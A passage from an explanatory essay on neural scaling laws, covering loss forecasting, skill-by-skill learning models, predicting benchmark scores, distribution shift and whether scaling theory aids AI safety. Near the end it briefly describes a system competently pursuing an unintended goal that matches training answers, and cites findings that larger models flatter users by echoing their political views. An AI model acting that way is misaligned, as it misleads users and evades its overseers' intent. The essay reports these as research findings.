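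The forecaster also has to estimate the floor, which can't be measured until the curve begins to level off, so small models give poor estimates of it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted the usual law to several independent samples of 128 training runs, with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out, mainly because the estimated floors varied so much.

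Uncertainty about the floor can reverse a comparison. Lourie and colleagues compared pre-norm transformers, which use normalization layers to control the size of internal signals before each processing step, with post-norm transformers, which do so afterward. Post-norm appeared to win at sizes beyond those tested when each version had its own fitted floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead when both shared one. Lourie and colleagues favor pre-norm, partly because it did better in the range they measured and partly because it was easier to tune.

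Tuning is a source of error. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of randomly chosen training settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Someone who tries four settings therefore has about a 28 percent chance of finding a good one for the small model and a 73 percent chance for the large one. A study that tries few settings will tend to overstate the loss of small models most, which makes the curve look too steep and the forecast too optimistic.

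Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law when they tried four settings per model size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Such a search is feasible for small models, since one run of a billion-parameter model uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million parameters. In their tests, the resulting law extrapolated well over about a factor of ten in model size. They recommend comparing curves near the data rather than simply choosing the model with the lowest extrapolated loss.

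### Skills learned one at a time

Even a perfect loss forecast leaves open what the model will have learned. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that networks learn discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A network either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The share of predictions that depend on quantum k falls as a power law, p_k ~ k^(-α). (The original writes this exponent as α + 1.)

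If every missing quantum adds the same error to the predictions that need it, a network with the first n quanta has a reducible loss proportional to the sum of p_k over the rest, which falls as n^(-(α-1)). Suppose that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, and that learning it takes a number of steps proportional to 1/p_k. Then

L(N) ~ N^(-(α-1)), L(t) ~ t^(-(1-1/α))

These exponents match those of linear regression on a random-teacher target, with quanta in place of eigenmodes. The shape of the total loss curve is therefore not enough to tell whether a network acquires skills suddenly or improves gradually at everything.

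Michaud and colleagues built a task with this structure, called multitask sparse parity. Part of each input selects one of 500 subtasks, and the rest is a string of 100 bits. The correct answer depends on whether three of those bits, different for each subtask, contain an odd or even number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks follow a power law with α = 1.4. In networks with one hidden layer, the loss on a single subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power law.

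The arithmetic shows why the steps disappear in the average. When a network learns quantum n, the remaining reducible loss drops by a fraction of about (α-1)/n. For α = 1.4 and an unlimited supply of quanta, the numbers are

| Quantum | Training time needed (first quantum = 1) | Reducible loss left just before | Drop in that remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 32% |
| 10 | 25 | 33% | 3.9% |
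| 100 | 630 | 13% | 0.40% |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 5.1% | 0.04% |

Learning the thousandth quantum takes the network from guessing to answering correctly on that subtask, but changes the total loss by only one part in 2,500. At most, the total loss can be used to estimate how many quanta the network has learned, and even that estimate is sensitive to errors in the reducible loss. With α = 1.4, misstating the reducible loss by a factor of 1.4 throws the estimate off by a factor of 2.3. With the loss exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured for a family of language models, the same error throws it off by a factor of about 60.

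To predict when a skill will appear, a forecaster would need to know how often the skill helps. Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating this frequency from the training text. In their model, a skill that helps a tenth as often takes ten times as many training steps to learn, and the network also needs enough parameters for all the more frequent skills. If model size and training time grow together at the compute-optimal rate, the rarer skill takes about 50 times as much compute for α = 1.4 and about 80 times for α = 1.083.

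The evidence that language has this structure is thin. Michaud and colleagues examined the Pythia models, a family of public language models trained on the same text, with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters. The loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They interpret the second pattern as a sign that most predictions rely on many quanta, but it would also be consistent with learning that isn't discrete. They call discreteness probably their riskiest assumption. The abrupt drops could be noise, because there was only one training run at each size.

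"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also searched for the quanta directly by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which weights of the smallest model each prediction depended on. Many groups had a recognizable theme, such as continuing a numerical sequence. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, while the loss curve implied 1.08. The loss exponent equals this exponent minus 1, so the group sizes are compatible with loss exponents from at least 0.04 to 0.44, and their agreement with the loss curve is weak evidence for the model.

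### Predicting one skill from another

The quantization model assumes when each skill appears. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive the timing from training dynamics. Their model already contains a function g_k that solves subtask k, and its output is Σ a_k b_k g_k, where a_k and b_k are trainable. As in a two-layer network, each of the two weights speeds up the growth of the other. For unlimited data, the strength R_k = a_k b_k with which the model has learned skill k follows

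R_k(t) / S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) - 1) exp(-2η p_k S t))

where S is the full strength and η is the learning rate. This is an S-shaped curve. If a skill starts at a thousandth of its full strength, it rises from 5 to 95 percent while training time grows by a factor of about 2.5. The frequency p_k shifts the curve in time but doesn't change its shape on a logarithmic axis, so skill k emerges after a time proportional to k^α. With α = 1.4, when skill 100 is nearly complete, skill 190 is just starting to rise, and about 90 skills are partly learned at once. This overlap smooths the total loss further.

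The model has the same exponents for model size and time as the quantization model, and its compute exponent is (α-1)/(α+1), again the value for a random-teacher target in linear regression. A real network has to learn the functions g_k, so Nam and colleagues added a correction for the extra time, data and neurons this takes. They set the correction using a network trained on one skill, and the corrected model then predicted roughly when a two-layer network would learn each of five skills as training time, data or width increased. In a small transformer, the emergence times also followed k^α.

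This is the closest any of these models comes to a capability forecast, but the conditions were very favorable. Nam and colleagues set the skill frequencies themselves, and every skill was a parity problem on three bits, so a correction measured on one skill could apply to all. The network also took longer than predicted to finish learning each skill, and its results varied widely when width was the bottleneck. They acknowledge that their model leaves out complex interactions among skills.

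The timing also depends on whether skills develop in parallel. In the "Domino" model of *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), learning n skills takes time proportional to n. With α = 1.4, learning the hundredth skill requires 100 times as much total training time as learning the first, instead of 630 times, and the loss falls with the same exponent, 0.4, in time and in model size. The paper notes that equal exponents seem closer to published scaling laws, but does not claim that the model fully describes them.

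Hidden features also appear one at a time in the layered model of Wortsman Zurich and colleagues. In their simulations, finite size blurred the point at which each appeared.

### Why skills might have power-law frequencies

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, asks where the power law in frequencies comes from. Brill represents all possible inputs as points on a high-dimensional grid and links two neighboring points if the same simple function gives the right answer for both. Each cluster of linked points is a separate subtask. Brill assumes the links are random because a general-purpose learner's input format has no built-in relation to the task.

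Percolation theory, the study of randomly linked grids, then gives the cluster sizes. Above a critical density of links, one cluster dominates the grid, and the loss scales as in the data-manifold argument of Bahri and colleagues. At the critical density, there are clusters of all sizes, and in six or more dimensions the k-th largest has size proportional to k^(-2). This corresponds to α = 2 in the quantization model, so the loss exponent is 1 for model size and 1/2 for data.

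Brill regards these as the best exponents a learner could achieve. If so, the data exponents fitted to the Chinchilla runs, 0.28 and 0.37, leave some room for improvement. Halving the reducible loss takes 6.5 times as much data with an exponent of 0.37 and four times as much with 0.5. The exponent of 0.51 that Barkeshli and colleagues found for web text is already about at the limit. The prediction for model size is harder to check because it concerns effective degrees of freedom, whose relation to the number of parameters is unknown. Depending on the conversion, the predicted exponent in parameters would be 1 or about 0.39, compared with measured values of 0.34 and 0.35.

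Brill tested the theory on simulated clusters with a form of nearest-neighbor regression, and the results matched the predicted curves well. The tests used neither a neural network nor natural data. A forecaster would also need to know which cluster contains a given skill, but the theory describes only the overall distribution.

### From loss to test scores

Researchers who forecast test scores usually skip skills and fit a curve directly. A common choice is the logistic function

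score = a / (1 + exp(-k(L - L_mid))) + b

where L is the average loss on held-out text, and a, b, k and L_mid are fitted separately for each task. With k negative, the score rises from chance toward a ceiling as the loss falls.

A forecasting error in the loss can produce a much larger error in the predicted test score. Suppose the reducible loss is 0.40, and a forecaster predicts that 1,000 times as much compute will lower it to 0.10, but it falls only to 0.14. Suppose also that guessing scores 25 percent on a multiple-choice test, and that the midpoint of the score curve is at a reducible loss of 0.12. If the curve is gradual (k = -20), the predicted score is 70 percent and the actual score is 55 percent. If it is steep (k = -100), the predicted score is 91 percent and the actual score is 34 percent. The skill-by-skill models predict steep curves for tests of a single skill and gradual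 curves for tests that draw on many skills of different frequencies.

Performance on many tasks doesn't follow a simple curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from a scaling study by Samir Gadre and colleagues. Scores on only 18 of them (39 percent) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. Scores on the other 28 got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend.

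The choice of text for measuring loss can also change the conclusion. When loss was measured on web text, models trained on one dataset seemed to improve faster on CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, than models trained on another. The order reversed when loss was measured on computer code. Small differences in setup also matter. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in the data of Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean curve in another group's data. All these results come from two existing projects, so the 39 percent figure may not apply elsewhere, and some of the irregular tasks might look more regular over a wider range of losses.

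Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, measured how much error remains in predicted task scores when the loss is known exactly. They used the logistic curves to predict scores on 66 tasks from the true future loss, and the average error was 3.56 percentage points. The error was about four times as large on models from other families as on new runs of the kind used for fitting.

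Hu and colleagues also trained a small network to predict scores from the first 20 percent of a training run. Given past scores and the probability the model assigned to each of 256,000 tokens, the network had an average error of 1.99 points. They conclude that averaging the loss discards useful information. On eight of ten tests, a version given only past scores predicted better than one also given the average loss. The network given token probabilities correctly identified which of two training configurations would score higher 76.6 percent of the time, compared with about 64 percent for the logistic curves.

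Some direct forecasts have worked. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy from compute without using the loss. The fit used training budgets up to 6 × 10^21 operations, and the average error was below 3 points for budgets up to 6.7 times as large. The fit excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so the method can't predict when a model will first score above chance. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds context length to the formula and reports that the fits held on other models across three orders of magnitude in training compute.

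Average performance over many tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two approaches that combine results from many tasks. One relates the loss to the average error across tasks, and the other reduces the benchmark scores of about a hundred public models to a few underlying abilities. The skill-by-skill models offer a simple explanation. If each task has its own jumps, an average over many tasks will smooth them out, just as the total loss does.

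Loss predicts capabilities better when the training data stay the same. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar capabilities, whatever their size or architecture. The pre-norm and post-norm models that Lourie and colleagues trained also followed a common trend on several tests. The quantization model would predict this, because fixed data fix the order of the skills, so models with equal loss have roughly the same skills. New data change how frequently each skill is used, which changes the order.

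The finding helps in choosing between two architectures, since the one that reaches a given loss with less compute also reaches the corresponding capabilities with less compute. It can't be used to predict what those capabilities will be at a loss no model has reached. Developers also change their data between models and train the models further after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates the benchmark score that developers can realistically attain after such training, given the pretraining compute. It fits this relation to data from many existing models, without using their losses.

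### Extrapolating capabilities directly

The best-known forecasts of AI progress extend trends in measured capabilities rather than in loss. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines scores from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Neither method uses a spectrum, a loss exponent or any other quantity from the solvable models.

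These trends depend heavily on the period a forecaster chooses. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Over one year, the faster trend multiplies the horizon by 17 and the slower one by 3.6. METR later lowered some recent values by up to 20 percent, and in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

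Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, estimates that the best score on its capabilities index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have fallen short by about 7 more points each year. The solvable models would not have helped predict this change, because each describes one training method on one fixed task, while measured capabilities also reflect new data, new methods and larger budgets.

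Direct extrapolation measures something close to what people want to know, and it includes every source of progress. But it can't separate those sources, so it can't show when one is about to run out.

### Whether theory could improve the forecasts

Simon and colleagues admit that theory currently plays little role in everyday practice, but they expect major progress in the coming years in several areas, including predicting scaling laws. They also argue that theory could support regulation by identifying the variables that matter in large models. Brill argues more specifically that forecasters need to know how close current exponents are to the best possible ones, because they can't determine from a measured exponent alone whether a better method might improve it.

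By contrast, Hu and colleagues' predictor assumes no formula and outperforms the usual formulas. They recommend more flexible methods that can learn from the growing number of public training runs. If that approach continues to work, forecasters may not need to understand why scores rise. It would still depend on future models resembling the ones it learned from, though in their tests the predictor performed better on unfamiliar model families than the logistic curves did.

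Lourie and colleagues (2025) ask for a theory that explains exactly when scaling is unpredictable. This seems more realistic than deriving a test score from a spectrum. Such a theory could help a forecaster recognize that a bottleneck is about to change, or that a test depends on a few rare skills, so its scores will probably jump. The clearest way to check predictions about individual skills would be to estimate from a training corpus how often a skill helps, predict the model size at which it will appear, and then train the models. Nam and colleagues have done something similar for parity problems, but neither they nor Michaud and colleagues have done it for a skill in real text.

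## What a loss curve leaves out about behavior

The total loss hides the learning of single skills, and it also hides where a model's remaining errors lie. If v_k is the remaining error in the coefficient of mode k, the loss in the solvable models is

L = Σ λ_k v_k²

λ_k measures how much mode k varies in the training data, so even a large error in a mode adds little to the loss if that mode hardly varies there. Many different combinations of errors also give the same loss, and models with the same loss can behave very differently on new inputs.

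### Two models with equal loss

Suppose a task has one mode that varies a lot, with an eigenvalue of 1, and another that barely varies, with an eigenvalue of 0.0001. Model A has a small error in the first mode, and model B has a large error in the second. In deployment, the second mode varies as much as the first, so its eigenvalue rises to 1.

| | Errors (v_1, v_2) | Loss on training distribution | Loss in deployment |
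|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (0.01, 0) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Model B | (0, 1) | 0.0001 | 1 |

Before deployment, the loss gives no reason to prefer either model.

Lazy training tends to produce models like B. If both target coefficients are 1 and the weights start at zero, the errors after time t are exp(-t) and exp(-0.0001t). At t = 10, the loss is down to 0.0001, but the error in the second mode is still 0.999. That error doesn't fall to 0.01 until about t = 46,000. Between t = 10 and t = 1,000, the loss falls by less than a fifth, so the curve looks as if training has nearly finished. Gradient descent leaves its largest errors in the modes that vary least in the training data, which are also the modes where a change in the inputs can raise the loss most.

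With a power-law spectrum, a shift can change the exponent. Suppose the modes stay uncorrelated in deployment, but their eigenvalues fall as k^(-a), with a below α. After time t the model has still learned only the first t^(1/α) modes, and adding up the rest with their new eigenvalues gives a deployment loss of

t^(-(β - 1 + a/α))

In the worked example with α = 1.25 and β = 0.4, setting a = 1.125 lowers the exponent from 0.40 to 0.30. Halving the deployment loss then takes 10 times as much training instead of 5.7. The ratio of deployment loss to training loss grows as t^0.1, so the training curve becomes a worse guide to deployment loss as training continues.

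### Solving for a different test distribution

These calculations also suggest the best reply to the complaint that solvable models cover only the training distribution, which is that anyone who knows the eigenvalues for a new distribution can compute the loss on it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) derives a general formula for this loss in kernel regression on P examples.

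Rescale every mode so that its average square is 1 on the training distribution. Let O_jk be the average product of the rescaled modes j and k on the test distribution. If the two distributions are the same, O_jk is 1 for j = k and 0 otherwise. In the two-mode example, O_22 is 10,000. The average error left in rescaled mode k is

u_k = √λ_k c_k κ / (κ + P λ_k)

where κ is the number that fixed the ordinary kernel-regression curve. Without label noise or added regularization, the formula simplifies to

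L_test = Σ O_jk u_j u_k + (q' / (1 - q)) Σ u_k²

The first sum runs over all pairs of modes and gives the error of the average trained model on the test inputs. The second term is the extra error from the random choice of training examples. Here q is (1/P) Σ (P λ_k / (κ + P λ_k))², and q' is the same sum with each term multiplied by O_kk.

Modes that are uncorrelated in training can be correlated in testing, so their errors can reinforce or offset each other. A shift can therefore lower the loss as well as raise it. Canatar and colleagues demonstrated this with 1,000 MNIST images of eights and nines, using the formula to find one weighting of the images that should lower the test error and another that should raise it. The test errors of networks with 2,000 neurons per layer closely matched both predicted curves.

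They also solved a linear case in which the training data do not vary in some of the directions the target depends on. The inputs have 120 dimensions, and the target depends on 60 of them. If the training inputs vary in only 40 of those 60, the model's error on the training distribution goes to zero as examples accumulate. On test inputs that vary in every dimension, a permanent error remains, equal to the test variance times the sum of the squared target coefficients in the 20 missing directions. With fewer than 60 examples, however, the narrower training set gave a lower test error than one covering all 60 directions, because the 40 it covered accounted for nearly all of the target.

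*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) computes the exact error of random-feature models when the inputs change but the rule connecting inputs to labels stays the same, in the limit of many dimensions, examples and features. Once a model has more parameters than examples, adding parameters never increases its error on the shifted inputs. As these parameters are added, the errors on the original and shifted inputs also follow a straight line when plotted against each other, and the line is exact without a ridge penalty.

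This may explain a pattern that Benjamin Recht and colleagues found in image classifiers in 2019. Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the original CIFAR-10 test set tended to come with a gain of 1.7 points on a newly collected test set. If a linear relationship like this held everywhere, two or three measurements on shifted data would be enough to predict deployment error from an ordinary loss curve.

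But the line's slope depends on the shift, and Tripuraneni and colleagues found that the linear relation clearly fails when the model has fewer parameters than examples, as language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter do. The relation also need not hold during training. In the power-law example above, the two losses have exponents of 0.40 and 0.30, so plotting one against the other gives a curve rather than a line.

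### What the shift formulas need in advance

The formula for kernel regression needs the kernel's eigenvalues, the target coefficients and the overlaps O_jk. The overlaps are the hardest to get because they require the test distribution, which Canatar and colleagues acknowledge may be unavailable at training time. They also acknowledge that their theory describes neural networks only in the lazy regime. When a network learns features, its modes change during training, and so do their overlaps with the test data.

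They suggest extending the approach to a set of possible test distributions, which would give a worst case instead of a single prediction. A useful worst case may be hard to obtain on hard tasks. If every mode can have a variance of up to s in deployment, the loss can be as high as s Σ v_k². For β below 1, the sum of c_k² over the unlearned modes diverges, so this bound is infinite after any finite amount of training. Real inputs probably can't vary that strongly in so many modes, but a tighter bound would require knowing which variations can occur.

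A more recent solvable model suggests varying the training distribution instead. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, study in-context learning, in which a trained model infers a new rule from examples in its input without changing its weights. The rules are linear functions, and the model is a simplified transformer with m layers. Each layer in effect takes one step of gradient descent on the examples.

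If the inputs have the same covariance in every training context, the network can store the inverse of that covariance in its weights. Given enough examples per context, even one layer then reaches zero loss. The solution breaks when the covariance changes. In a direction whose variance is r times its training value, the formula gives a squared error of

(1 - r)^(2m)

relative to a model that always answers zero.

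| Variance relative to training, r | 1 layer | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 4 | 256 |

Additional layers reduce the error if the variance increases by less than a factor of two. Beyond that factor, they amplify the error, and the network does worse than one that ignores its input. In simulations, Bordelon and colleagues gradually rotated the covariance away from the training covariance, and the loss rose at every depth they tried.

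When every training context instead had its own randomly rotated covariance, the network could no longer memorize the inverse of a single covariance matrix. It learned a general form of gradient descent that works for any rotation. This solution's loss falls with depth m as m^(-β), so it does not reach zero with a finite number of layers. The network trained only on the original fixed covariance therefore has the lower loss on that covariance, and someone choosing by that loss alone would pick it even though it is brittle when the covariance changes.

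### Actions, goals and later training

In all these models, the input distribution does not depend on the model's answers, but a system that acts changes the inputs it receives next. If model B's mistakes led it into situations where the second mode varied more, its deployment eigenvalues would depend on its own errors. The overlaps O_jk would then have to be solved for as part of the problem and could not be specified beforehand.

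In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) identify a gap in scaling theory. Existing models assume a constant data distribution, but in reinforcement learning, which trains a system on rewards for its actions, the distribution changes as the system learns. Several groups have nevertheless reported scaling laws for reinforcement learning, so a theory would have regularities to explain. In 2026, Simon and colleagues still listed extending solvable models to reinforcement learning as an open question.

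The equations also have no variable for a goal. The coefficients c_k describe the right answers, and v_k measures the distance from them. Suppose two systems answer every training input correctly, one because it pursues the intended goal and the other because it pursues a different goal that leads to the same answers on those inputs. Both have zero training loss. If they later diverge, the model can represent the difference only as an error in modes that were absent from the training data. The size of this error does not indicate whether the system is confused or competently pursuing a different goal.

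A pretraining loss curve also leaves out later training stages. Developers fine-tune language models after pretraining, often using human ratings of their answers, and this can change the models' behavior in ways the pretraining loss does not predict. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues as a sign that the feedback process rewards the wrong thing. The study found that larger models were more likely to repeat the political views of the person they were talking to. This undesirable behavior increased with scale, although a scaling law for the loss would predict only improvement.

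### What matched losses can hide

In a linear model with fixed features, gradient descent that starts from zero has only one possible end point. A nonlinear network can reach the lowest possible loss with many different sets of weights, and the training procedure affects which set it finds.

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested whether this choice matters for language models. They generated artificial text from a random grammar, a simple chain of hidden states, and an existing language model restricted to 2,000 tokens. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could calculate the lowest achievable loss. They then trained networks to fill in missing words and measured how well the networks transferred to other tasks, such as classifying parts of a sentence.

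Near the lowest loss, networks with almost the same loss differed in how well they transferred to other tasks. Accuracy on those tasks kept rising when training continued after the loss leveled off, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. Networks trained with an extra objective designed to harm transfer did worse at the same loss.

Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to the training algorithm's tendency to find flat minima, meaning weights around which the loss rises only slowly. They proved that SGD has this tendency in a simplified setting, and flatness correlated strongly with transfer in their experiments. The two-mode example suggests a simpler explanation for part of the effect. In that example, training from t = 10 to t = 46,000 removes almost all of the second error but lowers the loss by only 0.0001. A change that small would be invisible next to the floor of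 3.196 for the grammar text.

This explanation can't account for everything they found. They also considered an idealized model that represents a sentence internally as the list of correct word probabilities. This model has the lowest possible loss, yet a linear classifier performed better on a trained network's representations than on this list.

These results seem to conflict with the finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar capabilities, but both can be true because the differences in the artificial-text experiments were most prominent near the lowest possible loss. In 2022, Liu and colleagues considered losses that low computationally out of reach for real large-scale data. But they also cite a finding by Yi Tay and colleagues that deep, narrow transformers transferred better than shallow, wide ones with the same loss. Loss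 on a fixed dataset therefore seems to be a good but imperfect guide to performance on other tasks. None of these comparisons measured a model's goals or how it acts when its choices have consequences.

Equal exponents can hide differences too. Nikolaou and colleagues trained small image networks in two ways, widening the network on a small fixed dataset and adding data to a small fixed network. The loss fell with an exponent of about 0.5 in both cases, on three image datasets. At the point of lowest test loss, the effective number of eigenmodes in the NTK generally rose with width but fell with the amount of data. (The paper's introduction has it falling in both cases, which contradicts the measurements.)

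The sum of the eigenvalues also responded differently to width and to data, which the two loss curves alone would not show. Wider networks started with a larger sum, which then grew at about the same rate relative to the improvement in training loss. More data left the starting sum unchanged but made it grow faster.

This evidence is about what happens inside the networks and doesn't establish that they would behave differently on new inputs. The match between the exponents may also depend on the setup. Bahri and colleagues had found exponents near 1 under similar conditions. Nikolaou and colleagues could not reproduce that result and suggest that different learning rates and initializations may be responsible.

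### Whether better theory makes AI safer

Simon and colleagues give three reasons to build a theory of deep learning: scientific understanding, practical engineering, and safety. For safety, they expect theory to help with regulation and with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal mechanisms behind a network's behavior. Researchers in that field often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, or that a mechanism occupies a small, identifiable part of the network. A theory of training could establish when these assumptions hold and explain how the mechanisms form.

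They accept that high-level behavior matters and that their theory is far removed from it. They compare the mathematical theory of deep learning to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of capabilities, personality and goals to psychology, and they expect all three to be necessary. The argument that theory helps safety is therefore indirect, since theory would have to improve interpretability, which would then have to improve our understanding of behavior. So far, the scaling models have done little to improve interpretability. An eigenmode is defined by how much it varies in the data, and it need not correspond to anything a person would recognize as a concept.

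Simon and colleagues argue that safety will still require some human oversight even if, as some expect, AI systems work out the theory on their own. A theory that people can follow would help with that oversight, unless we are willing to let AI systems oversee themselves.

Another objection is that better scaling theory mainly speeds up capabilities. They answer five objections, but not this one, and their list of practical goals begins with better performance from the same compute and data. Most applications of the theory so far support the objection. Better compute splits, learning-rate schedules and optimizers reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss, and developers can use them immediately. The benefits for oversight depend on research that is still at an early stage.

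The speedup has probably been modest, because the loss changes little near the best compute split and developers were already using learning-rate schedules much like the one Bordelon and Mori derived.

Some safety researchers also want better scaling theory. Anwar and colleagues list the poorly understood effects of scale among their 18 foundational challenges, partly because capabilities that appear abruptly are hard to anticipate in a risk assessment. That argument supports theories that predict specific capabilities more than it supports theories that give a better scaling exponent.

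Theory under distribution shift has a stronger case for being useful to safety, because it concerns errors that a low training loss can hide. It also has other uses, as when Canatar and colleagues used their formula to choose which digits to train on and lowered the test error for the same number of examples. For safety, the more useful next step would be a way to find large errors in rarely varying modes before deployment, without knowing the deployment distribution exactly.
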